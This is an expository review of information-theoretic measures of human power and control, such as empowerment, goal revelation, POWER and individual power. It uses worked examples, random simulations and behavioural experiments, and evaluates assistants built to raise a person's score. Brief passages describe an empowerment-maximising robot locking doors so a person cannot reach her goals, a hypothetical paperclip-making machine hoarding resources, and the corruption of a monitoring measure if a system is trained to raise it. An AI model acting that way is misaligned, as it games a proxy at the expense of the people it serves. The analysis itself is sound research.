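For example, if a person can attain each of four goals with probability 0.9, then at ζ = 1 the error rate is at most 0.1 and the floor is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. At ζ = 2 her power is lower, the upper bound on the error rate rises to 0.19, and the floor falls to 1.00 bit. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the higher exponent only weakens the guarantee.

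The floor on revelation rises with individual power and reaches log₂ N when the person can attain every goal with certainty. Revelation itself can still fall as her power rises. The floor is guaranteed only for the behaviour that the model predicts, so it may not hold if the model is wrong about her.

Goal revelation falls short of log₂ N when different goals lead to the same behaviour or different behaviour leads to the same results. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate these two losses exactly. Suppose the occupant of room 1 might also want soup, and presses the left button for either tea or soup. This loses 0.67 of the possible 1.58 bits, leaving 0.92. In room 2, noise in the machine removes a further 0.75 bits. A person with a hundred goals and only two ways of acting can't reveal more than 1 bit, however reliably she acts.

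None of the four quantities measures how much control a person exerted. If we know that an occupant of room 1 wants tea, and she always presses left and gets it, her realised influence is 0, because directed information measures variation in her actions and she always does the same thing.

### Seven switches and four doors

High empowerment, however, guarantees neither revelation nor attainment, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with an example they call a toggle board. A person stands in a hall with a panel of seven switches and four doors, each leading to a room. She has three steps, and each of her four possible goals is to enter a different room. A robot can either make the switches work and lock the doors, or unlock the doors and disconnect the switches.

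If the switches work, she can flip any one of the seven or do nothing at each step. That makes 8³ = 512 distinguishable sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. But she can't enter any room because the doors are locked. Whichever room she wants, she pushes at its door and nothing changes, so revelation is also 0.

With working doors, she can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never enter one. That makes 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits. She can attain every goal for certain, and revelation is 2 bits, the maximum for four goals. A robot that maximised her empowerment would lock the doors. Adding switches or steps can make the robot's preference for the panel arbitrarily strong.

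Counting whole sequences inflates both scores but doesn't cause the reversal. If we count only final states, three steps can produce 64 patterns of switches, or 6 bits, while the doors lead to five final positions, or 2.32 bits. She could use the switches to signal which room she wants, but that would reveal at most 2 bits, and she would still be in the hall.

Defenders of empowerment could measure only her influence on where she is, which would give the panel a score of 0. But the modeller would first have to know that rooms matter and switches don't, and empowerment was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

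Individual power also relies on that judgement. If we add every final pattern of the switches to the list of goals, she can attain 64 goals with the panel and only five with the doors (the four rooms and the pattern with every switch off). Individual power is then 6 bits for the panel and 2.32 bits for the doors, the same as empowerment. So the example is a strong objection to leaving goals out of the measure, but individual power avoids the problem only if the list excludes things that nobody wants.

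### Swapped buttons

Goal revelation doesn't guarantee attainment either. Suppose a machine gives a person the drink he wants, tea or coffee, with probability 0.9, and otherwise gives nothing. An observer can infer exactly what he wanted from a drink but learns nothing from an empty tray, so revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wiring and the person keeps pressing the same buttons, revelation is still 0.9 bits, but any drink he gets is the one he didn't want.

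| Wiring | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Swapped | 0.9 bits | 0% | 0 bits |

An observer who knows about the swap learns as much from seeing coffee as she previously learned from seeing tea. Revelation depends only on how well the results distinguish the goals, and swapping the results doesn't change that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that no quantity that ignores which result belongs to which goal can guarantee attainment. The same is true of empowerment, which is 0.9 bits with either wiring.

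The example assumes that the person doesn't adapt. Someone who noticed the swap would press the other button and succeed 90 per cent of the time again. Capability would be the same for both machines if we measured it under the best possible behaviour, so they differ only because we measure it under predicted behaviour. Whether a swap disempowers people in practice depends on how quickly they discover it and how much harm their mistakes do in the meantime.

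Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, whom Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite, noticed that scrambling an interface's keys does not change how much information each command carries about the next state. To fix this, they reward the interface when users' commands depend closely on the situation, assuming that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface. Capability detects the scramble without that assumption, but it requires a list of goals and a model of how the person pursues them.

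### Success under pursuit and success by chance

The floor based on guessing requires exclusive goals, so it can't be applied to the patient in Leeds. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second floor that allows goals to overlap. It uses two numbers. The first, p, is the probability that a person satisfies the goal she is pursuing. The second, q, is the probability that the same behaviour satisfies a goal picked at random from the list, which equals the average number of goals satisfied divided by N. Goal revelation is then at least

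d(p‖q) = p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The proof reduces everything the observer sees to one yes-or-no question, whether the events satisfied a given goal. The formula measures how much the answer tends to differ between the person's real goal and an unrelated one. Discarding the other details can't add information, so the result can't exceed revelation.

For somebody with no influence, pursuing a goal makes no difference, so p = q and the floor is 0. If the patient's list has sixteen goals, of which eight will be met whatever she wants and eight are impossible, then p and q are both 0.5 and the floor is 0. The diner with eight dishes always gets the one she wants, so p is 1, q is 1/8 and the floor is 3 bits. Individual power is 3 bits for both the patient and the diner. In Barry's terms, q corresponds to luck and p − q to decisiveness.

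This only partly solves the problem of luck, because d is positive whether p is above or below q. With the correct wiring, p is 0.9 and q is 0.45, so d is 0.65 bits. With the swapped wiring, p is 0 and q is still 0.45, so d is 0.86 bits, and the machine that always gets it wrong scores higher. We therefore also have to check that p is greater than q before treating a high d as a good sign.

Averaging over goals can also hide influence. Suppose a machine serves tea correctly but mixes up the other three drinks: coffee drinkers get soup, soup drinkers get juice and juice drinkers get coffee. Both p and q are 0.25 and the floor is 0, although the occupants' choices completely determine the drinks and revelation is 2 bits. Broad goals also weaken the floor. Adding "get a hot drink" to tea and coffee in room 1 lowers the floor from 1 bit to 0.58. Adding it in room 3 leaves the floor at 0, while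 individual power at ζ = 1 rises from 0 to 1 bit.

The floor is, however, easier to measure than capability. Capability concerns what a person would attain if she pursued goals she may not have, and records don't contain that information. But p and q are averages over actual interactions, so one can estimate them from logs that record which goal each user pursued and which goals the result satisfied. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using the floor to monitor how much influence the users of a deployed AI system retain. They advise against training a system to raise it, because that would corrupt the measurement. The estimate also depends on correct labels, and a user's real goal can be hard to establish from a log.

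### How often the measures agree

The counterexamples show how far apart the quantities can be. To investigate how far apart they usually are, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, or 50,000 states in total. Each state is a table like those for the three rooms, with eight actions and five outcomes. They drew each action's distribution over the outcomes uniformly from all possible distributions. The five outcomes are the goals, ζ is 1, and the simulated person always takes the action most likely to attain her goal.

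In every state, the four quantities were in the order the theorem requires. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, and goal revelation averaged 0.497 bits, or 85 per cent of empowerment. The floor averaged 0.274 bits, a little over half of goal revelation. Most of the observer's remaining uncertainty, 1.69 bits on average, came from noise in the outcomes. Only 0.14 bits came from different goals leading to the same action.

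The researchers then compared how the quantities rank the 50 states within each environment. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.58 to 0.75.

| Pair of quantities | Rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and floor | 0.58 | not reported |

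A correlation of 0.75 means that two quantities rank about 88 of every 100 pairs of states in the same order, and 0.58 means about 79. The floor rises with individual power here, so the last row also compares the ranking by individual power with the ranking by empowerment.

Agreement on the best state is better than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests, since two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2 per cent of the time. When the choices differ, they are usually close. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation. However, agreement falls as the tables grow. The correlation between empowerment and revelation is 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes, and 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

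The researchers acknowledge that their set-up also makes the measures more likely to agree. Every outcome is a goal, so there are no useless switches, and every action has the effect the person expects, so no wiring is swapped. She also makes only one choice and never makes a mistake. We therefore can't infer from the correlations how closely the measures would agree in a realistic environment, where any of these conditions might fail.

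The paper is a preprint, and its authors disclose extensive use of language models. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, drafted the text, did the derivations and wrote the code. One author directed the work, chose which results to keep and revised the main text. Google's Gemini and other copies of Claude checked the mathematics and citations. The authors take full responsibility for the result. A reader can check both counterexamples by hand, and the bounds rest on well-known inequalities. The simulation is harder to check without running the published code.

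### The three rooms under every measure

The table gives undiscounted scores with A and B as the only goals or outcomes. The last column shows the effect of adding C, which no button produces. For goal revelation and realised influence, we assume that an occupant who wants C presses the left button. Measures of one agent's power over another don't apply, because each room has only one occupant.

| Measure | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | With C added |
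|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible outcomes | 2 | 2 | 2 | no change |
| Outcomes the occupant can guarantee | 2 | 0 | 0 | no change |
| Relative reachability (loss from room 1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0, 0.17, 0.33 |
| Inclusion of lotteries | highest | middle | lowest | no change |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.19 bits | 0 bits | no change |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.5 | no change |
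| Average capability | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67, 0.5, 0.33 |
| Individual power, ζ = 1 | 1 bit | 0.58 bits | 0 bits | no change |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | 1 bit | 0.17 bits | −1 bit | no change |
| Goal revelation and realised influence | 1 bit | 0.19 bits | 0 bits | 0.92, 0.17, 0 bits |
| Both floors on revelation, ζ = 1 | 1 bit | 0.19 bits | 0 bits | 0.33, 0.08, 0 bits |

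## Whether the measures match what people mean by control

Every measure of the occupant's power except the simple count of possible outcomes ranks room 1 above room 3. This is weak evidence for any of them, because hardly anyone would propose a measure that reversed the order. To test whether a measure matches what people mean by control, we need cases where it could turn out wrong.

### What would count as evidence

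Axioms and worked examples rarely test whether a measure matches what people mean by control, because authors choose them to fit intuitions they already hold. Heitzig and Potham's formula agrees with their intuition about guaranteed outcomes and coin tosses only because they built that intuition in as the reliability axiom. An axiom tests a measure only when it has consequences its authors didn't foresee, such as a fair full of raffles scoring higher than a shop.

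Better evidence would come from people who had no part in designing the measure. The most direct test would be to show them pairs of situations, ask which gives more control, and compare their answers with the measure's scores.

Researchers can also let people choose between situations with equal rewards and see whether they pick the one with the higher score. But people also choose for other reasons. A tea drinker may prefer the tea machine to room 2 and still say she has no control over the machine. Raising people's scores and checking whether they get more of what they want has a similar weakness, since people also do better when a task becomes easier.

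Evidence for one measure also supports another only if the two agree on the cases tested. For example, an experiment that compared room 1 with room 3 would support empowerment, POWER and individual power equally.

### Maps of POWER in a maze

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER for every cell of several small grids and mazes. At each step the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring cell. Each cell has an independent reward between 0 and 1.

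On a three-by-three grid, the agent has more POWER in the centre than in a corner. In a maze, a short-sighted agent (discount factor 0.01) has the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and the least at dead ends, and all junctions score about the same. For a far-sighted agent (discount factor 0.99), the highest scores lie in a few cells near the middle of the maze. This agent has more POWER at a junction that is at most seven steps from any cell than at one that is at least ten steps from the far corner. Harris found the same pattern on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

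These results are as expected, but the short-sighted map follows directly from the formula. For a very impatient agent, a cell scores k/(k + 1) if the agent can reach k cells from it at the next step, so the map shows how many exits each cell has. Empowerment over one step ranks the cells in the same order.

| Position | Cells available at the next step | POWER, very impatient agent | Empowerment, one step |
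|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Corridor | 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| Three-way junction | 4 | 0.80 | 2 bits |

The concentration of POWER in the middle of the maze is also weaker than it looks. Harris notes that it is only relative to other cells at the same discount factor, and that POWER rises everywhere as the agent becomes more patient. On the three-by-three grid, a very impatient agent scores 0.75 in a corner and 0.83 in the centre. For an extremely patient agent, both scores approach 0.9, because it can walk to the best of the nine cells and stay there. The animation of how the map changes with the discount factor hides these shrinking differences, because the colours in each frame run from that frame's lowest score to its highest.

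This flattening seems right for a maze in which every move is reversible, since someone with unlimited time loses little by starting at a dead end. But nobody asked people to rank the cells, so the maps show only whether the measure matches the expectations of those who drew them.

### Cases from readers

A reader of the maps offered three cases in which POWER seems to disagree with what people usually mean by power. In the first, Fred wants to buy a used car, and he and the seller would both accept any price from $5,000 to $10,000. Fred publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000, and the seller's best reply is to accept. Fred now has fewer options but seems to have gained power.

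Harris replied that the answer depends on the situation, because giving up options is a disadvantage but limiting the other side's options is an advantage. He had seen a similar trade-off in his two-agent simulations, where one agent could trap the other in a dead-end corridor only by standing at the entrance, which restricted its own movement. Being able to set the trap was valuable to the agent, but it had more POWER when it kept its own freedom of movement. The options Fred gives up are ones nobody would want, such as paying $9,000. A measure that counts them equally with paying $5,000 has the same problem as one that counts dishwater as a drink.

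The reader also suggested that babies would have more power than adults, because every decision in a finite life closes off some possibilities. Harris agreed with the reasoning and proposed testing it by sending a simulated agent to a permanent "death" state after a fixed number of turns. The result would depend heavily on the discount factor, because an adult can do far more than a baby over an afternoon, but over eighty years a baby with the best possible policy can become a surgeon or a pilot, while a retired clerk can't. People make this distinction when they say that a baby is helpless but has potential.

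The third case is a machine that is superhuman at making paperclips but useless for any other goal. Most people would call it powerful, but an average over many goals gives it a low score. Harris answered with what he called a hypothetical story, in which a machine bent on making paperclips first gathers resources useful for many goals, then uses them up and ends with zero POWER. That machine could have pursued other goals, so the story doesn't answer the objection, which is about a machine that never could. The zero is also doubtful, because with uniform rewards any state that lasts forever scores 0.5. People may call the single-goal machine powerful because it could defeat everyone else's goals, which is power over others and doesn't require many goals of its own.

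Another reader raised a related objection about chess. A player with pieces in the centre of the board seems to have a kind of power, even though the only goal is to win. The reader thought this power was the ability to respond to whatever the opponent does. The maps' author conceded that his version of POWER for several agents explains little about this case, because it assumes that one agent learns far faster than the other. It could represent chess only as a human playing a superintelligent machine. He suspected, however, that if one player moved at random and the other had a range of possible goals involving the pieces, high POWER would often coincide with high mobility.

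His suggestion replaces the single goal with many. We can also keep winning as the only goal, and then individual power is ζ times the logarithm of the probability of winning. Strong positions score higher than weak ones on this measure, provided the model allows for opponents who make mistakes. Between perfect players, every position is already won, drawn or lost, so extra mobility adds nothing. With one goal, power depends only on the chance of success, so a player who can force checkmate through a single line of moves has the maximum power, however few other good moves she has.

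### Choosing between gambling rooms

A few readers' reactions are a small sample, and they chose their cases to make trouble. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, instead ran experiments on what people choose. They used instrumental divergence, which measures how much the available actions differ in the outcomes they make likely. If two actions give the outcomes the probabilities P₁ and P₂, and P* is the average of the two, the divergence is

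D = ½ Σ_o P₁(o) · log₂[P₁(o)/P*(o)] + ½ Σ_o P₂(o) · log₂[P₂(o)/P*(o)].

This is the mutual information between action and outcome when the agent takes each action half the time, so it never exceeds empowerment. In this experiment the two are equal.

Twenty-four students at the University of California, Irvine, played an imaginary casino with four slot machines. Every machine gave a red token with probability 0.3. With probability 0.7, two of the machines gave a green token and the other two gave a blue one. Before each block of six plays, the students chose a "room" with two machines. A uniform room had two machines of the same kind, and a mixed room had one of each. The table gives undiscounted scores for both kinds of room, with the three colours as the goals.

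| Measure | Mixed room | Uniform room |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outcomes | 3 | 2 |
| Instrumental divergence and empowerment | 0.7 bits | 0 bits |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| Individual power, ζ = 1 | 0.77 bits | 0 bits |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | 0.10 bits | −0.79 bits |

When both rooms offered the same average pay, the students chose the mixed room more often than chance. The effect size was d = 1.02, meaning the average preference was about as large as the standard deviation between students. With only 24 students, the true effect could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 1.5. Since all the measures score the mixed room higher, the result doesn't show which of them describes what the students wanted.

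The students may also have wanted the mixed room for the money, though the winnings were fictional. The tokens' values changed every few blocks, always after the students had committed to a room, and having both a green and a blue machine insured them against these changes. Suppose green becomes worth $2, blue $1 and red $3. A room with two green machines then pays $2.30 a play on average, and one with two blue machines pays $1.60. A student in the mixed room can earn $2.30 by switching to the green machine, or switch to the blue machine if blue becomes the better colour instead.

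In some blocks the average pay also differed between the rooms. Students in these blocks showed no clear preference for a uniform room worth $2.30 over a mixed room worth $1.95, and Mistry and Liljeholm infer that they gave up money for control. But $1.95 is the average of the mixed room's two machines. A student who used only the better machine would earn $2.30 there too, so she could have chosen the mixed room without giving up any money.

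A second experiment tested whether the students just liked variety. Another 24 students could play a room themselves or let a computer alternate between its machines. In a mixed room the computer produces all three colours, so the student gets variety without control. The students chose the mixed room more often when they would play it themselves and the computer would play the uniform one than when the roles were reversed (d = 0.49, p = 0.025). With the roles reversed, their choices were close to chance. That comparison is ambiguous, because a student who liked both variety and playing for herself would have had a reason to choose either room when the roles were reversed.

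A different comparison avoids this problem. Students preferred their own play to the computer's more strongly when both rooms were mixed than when both were uniform (d = 0.45, p about 0.04). Neither a liking for variety nor a general preference for their own play explains that difference, so it is better evidence that people value choices that affect the outcome. The support is still modest, given the p-value and the sample of 24 people.

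### Control for its own sake or for what it brings

Norton and Liljeholm, in *The Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Mediates a Preference for High-Agency Environments* (2020), repeated the task with 26 people in a brain scanner. Participants could win up to $15. Like the earlier participants, they chose mixed rooms more often when they would play the rooms themselves (p = 0.01). When at least one room offered real control, a model that added a bonus for divergence to the expected money predicted their choices better than two models based on money alone. Activity in two regions of the prefrontal cortex correlated with this combined value of money and divergence.

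The divergence bonus suggests that people treat control as rewarding in itself. But both money models calculated the rooms' values from the previous round's token prices, so neither included the mixed room's value as insurance. The bonus may have predicted choices well because it was a proxy for that missing value.

Liljeholm (2022), in *Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization*, tested this explanation with 120 people recruited online, who could earn up to $7 on top of a fixed payment. They made 48 choices between rooms containing machines, and pie charts showed them each machine's probabilities. The colours' values changed every round, could be negative, and appeared only after the choice.

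Liljeholm compared three models of how people value a room. All of them included past winnings and a general liking for playing oneself. One added a bonus for divergence. Another, the planning model, took every combination of values the colours might have, from −$3 to $3, and averaged what the better machine would pay in each case. For the mixed room in the 2016 experiment, this average would be $0.80 a play, compared with zero for a uniform room.

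The planning model performs the same calculation as POWER in a one-step situation. It fitted the choices better than the divergence model, with a very large effect size of 2.07. But the comparison score penalises the divergence model for its extra adjustable parameter. This penalty is the same for every person, so it increases the effect size, which measures how consistent the advantage was across people. The planning model's advantage over the model with neither addition had a smaller effect size of 0.41, but this comparison is more informative because both models have the same number of parameters.

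The participants' preference for control was weak. They chose the room with greater divergence 58 per cent of the time when they would play both rooms themselves and 54 per cent when the computer would play both (d = 0.20). The rooms differed less than in the earlier studies (the largest divergence was about 0.29 bits instead of 0.7), so we would expect a smaller effect.

Liljeholm also tested whether people cared about being able to avoid a colour completely. In one pair of rooms, only the room with slightly more divergence allowed this, and in another pair both rooms did. When participants played the more divergent room themselves, they preferred it more strongly in the first pair than in the second (d = 0.22). Some of this effect may come from a dislike of rooms with two identical machines, because the first pair included one. Participants avoided such rooms even when the computer would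 play, which neither the planning model nor the divergence model predicted.

The studies suggest that people value control mainly because it helps them get what they may later want. This favours average success over empowerment as a model of how people choose, but the four experiments come from one research group and use variants of one task. They also don't show which room people would say gave them more control.

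A person's sense of control can differ from the control they actually have. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about unusual experiences and odd beliefs were less inclined to play for themselves (r = −0.34). Liljeholm suggests they may have felt some control even over rooms the computer played.

People also choose for themselves more often than is useful. *Sensitivity to the Instrumental Value of Choice Increases Across Development* tested 92 people aged 10 to 25 in person and 150 aged 8 to 25 online. Participants chose for themselves more often when choosing was more useful, but they still overvalued it. People can therefore prefer one room to another because they like choosing for its own sake, which none of the power measures is designed to capture.

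### Dials and video games

Other experiments come closer to testing empowerment, which requires actions to have predictable effects and many effects to be available. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) uses the example of a light. A dimmer dial gives finer control than a switch, but a dial that chose a brightness at random would give less control than either. If the dials have 16 levels, empowerment is 4 bits for the dimmer, 1 bit for the switch and 0 for the random dial.

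In two studies, the paper compared this combination with control alone and variety alone, and found that children and adults were sensitive to both control and variety when they intervened to find out what causes what. That counts against measuring power by the number of possible outcomes, which would score the random dial and the dimmer equally. It doesn't favour empowerment over the measures closest to it, POWER and individual power, because they also rank the dimmer first and the random dial last.

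*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger sample of 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with four elements and combine them to create up to 720 objects. According to a later study, *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, the players tried to maximise empowerment by creating elements that made more reactions available.

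The measure in this game is close to a count of options. Each combination always has the same result, so empowerment has no noise to penalise, and the game can't test the main difference between empowerment and counting. It also can't easily separate a desire for control from a desire to discover more objects. An element that reacts with fifty others is useful even to a player who only wants to complete the collection. The large sample makes it unlikely that the pattern is due to chance, but it doesn't remove this ambiguity.

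Some researchers have studied how empowerment relates to people's feelings. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* reports that Melnikoff and colleagues linked empowerment with "flow", a feeling of effortless mastery. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when it was high. These feelings are closer to what people mean by control than their choice of slot machines is. But tasks with low empowerment are usually harder too, and failure is frustrating whatever causes it. A convincing test would keep the success rate the same and vary only how much the person's actions contribute to it, for example by comparing room 1 with a machine that always happens to serve what she wants.

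### Assistants that raise a person's score

If a measure captures control, a machine that raises a person's score on it should help her do more of what she wants. Several researchers have built assistants on this principle, but the assistants often maximise a substitute for the measure that inspired them.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that Du and colleagues (2020) proposed adding human empowerment to an assistant's reward, but in practice measured the diversity of the final states a person could reach instead of channel capacity. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) used a similar substitute for another agent's freedom of choice. If people perform better with such an assistant, this is evidence for the diversity measure, and it supports empowerment only where the two measures agree.

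Variety and control rise together when chance plays no part in the outcome, but they can differ when the environment is noisy. Random presses produce the same variety of drinks in rooms 1 and 3, so an assistant that judged the rooms by variety would have no reason to prefer room 1. Whether variety is a good enough substitute for control therefore depends on how much of the variety comes from the person.

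Myers and colleagues (2024) stay closer to the original idea. Their assistant learns a representation of which future states tend to follow from which situations, and uses it to maximise the influence of the person's actions on the future, without working out what she wants. Good results would support influence as an objective for tasks in which people care about the things they can influence. In a flight simulator, for example, a pilot who can steer more precisely can usually land more reliably. The hall with seven switches and four doors lacks this connection, so we could not predict what the assistant would do there from its success in the simulator.

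A user study that separates influence from attainment would need a task in which some controls don't help users reach their goals. One assistant could make more buttons and lights respond to the user, and another could make fewer respond but unlock the exits. Researchers could then record how often users reached their goals with each assistant and ask them how much control they had. If users of the first assistant reached fewer goals but reported more control, attainment would be the worse match for what people mean by control, even if it were the better objective for an assistant.

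### Cases that would tell the measures apart

Heitzig and Potham leave the empirical validation of individual power to a companion paper. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in random tables that, like the grid with a bystander, contained only simulated people. The experiments with slot machines, dials and video games cannot validate individual power either, because it was not among the measures compared.

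It would be useful to ask people which of Tarsney's two positions gives more control, because empowerment and individual power rank them in opposite orders. The positions could be described as two machines that each serve one of three drinks. The first lets the user rule out one drink and picks at random between the remaining two. The second serves the drink she names with probability 0.6.

| Measure | Rule out a drink | Name a drink |
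|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.58 bits | 0.21 bits |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| POWER, one drink rewarded at random | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Individual power, ζ = 1 | 0.58 bits | 0.85 bits |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | −0.42 bits | 0.11 bits |

If most people said that ruling out a drink gave them more control, this would count against individual power with either exponent. If most said that naming a drink gave them more control, it would count against empowerment and against POWER with uniform rewards. Coloured tokens would be better than drinks, because someone who hates soup has a special reason to value ruling it out.

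Another test could compare a menu of five options with a menu of 100. For a person who makes mistakes as the Boltzmann model assumes, the longer menu gives lower individual power with ζ = 2 but higher empowerment. Researchers could measure how often people pick the wrong item from each menu, calculate both scores from those error rates, and then ask people which menu gives them more control. Measuring the errors would also show whether the Boltzmann model describes people's mistakes, so a failure of the model wouldn't count as a failure of the measure.

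The same method could help choose the reliability exponent. If people say that room 2 gives more control than the tea machine, an exponent above 2.41 is too high. If they say that room 3 and the tea machine give equally little control, their judgment matches empowerment, POWER under uniform rewards and an exponent of 1, but not an exponent of 2, which gives the tea machine one bit more.
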